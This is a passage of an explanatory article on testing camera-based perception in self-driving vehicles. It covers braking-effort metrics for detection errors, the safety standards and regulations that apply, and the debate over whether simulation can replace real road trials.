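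The team can then calculate how hard the shuttle would have to brake in each run, as *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes. If the shuttle detects the pedestrian at 15.5 metres, it has to brake at 2 m/s². If it detects them a second later, it has to brake at about 4.7 m/s², which could throw standing passengers to the floor. The operator can therefore set a limit based on potential harm instead of the percentage of pictures the model gets right.

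### What standards and regulators require

Hoss and colleagues reviewed the main standards in 2021 and found that developers had a lot of freedom in how to test perception. ISO/PAS 21448, which deals with hazards from systems that work as designed, covers cars that a driver still supervises. According to its own text, it is probably not sufficient for higher levels of automation.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a set of claims backed by arguments and evidence. To support the claim that perception works acceptably, the developer must report the rates of missed objects and phantom objects, while other measures are optional. A developer could therefore meet the minimum without showing whether misses occur several times in a row, and the assessor would have to ask for that information.

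The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping is more specific about conditions. It covers cars that drive themselves on highways but can hand control back to the driver. A technical service, which is an independent testing body, checks how far the car's sensors can detect objects and whether they pick up small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of their field of view. The collision-avoidance tests also cover road conditions, lighting and weather. The technical service chooses the exact values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare the car for a known set of scenes.

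Newer documents address machine learning and simulation more directly. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its virtual tools are credible for that purpose, and the approval authority judges whether they are. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has issued guidance on how completely the data represent the operating conditions and how stable the trained model is.

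### Replacing real trials or directing them

Testers disagree about whether simulated evidence can replace real trials or should only show where to hold them. One argument for replacement is the distance that road trials require. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show that a system causes no more deaths than human drivers. A software update may require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. For these reasons, Ul Haq and colleagues consider closed-loop testing in a simulator inevitable.

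The case against replacing real trials with simulation is that a simulator can be wrong without anybody noticing. Hoss and colleagues regard real trials as essential for testing perception, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, where a system fails only in simulation, from false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails on the road. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can put people at risk and, as noted earlier, is harder to check with real trials.

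Using simulation only to choose which real trials to run avoids some of this danger, but it leaves the final claim with little support. If the shuttle team stages 30 independent approaches on foggy nights and the bus stops every time, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Anyone who accepts a claim of a lower rate on the basis of those trials is also relying on the simulated ones.

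A more workable answer is to decide separately for each part of the system whether simulation is enough. Whether the planner brakes in time after a one-second gap in detection depends on software and braking distances, not on how realistic the fog looks. The team can test this thousands of times in simulation, as Piazzoni and colleagues did, provided its model of the brakes is accurate. The length of the gaps in real fog depends on the camera and the detector, so the team needs real recordings to measure it. The team could also drive the bus on a closed track and insert virtual pedestrians into its camera images, which tests the real brakes without endangering anyone.

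Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise want testers to report which components were real and which were simulated, and to judge the evidence by the particular claim it is meant to support. They reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as perception accuracy and the car's behaviour. Even in those studies, measuring both doesn't show that an error in the images changed the driving. The link between image scores and harm has therefore been studied much less than the realism of the images.
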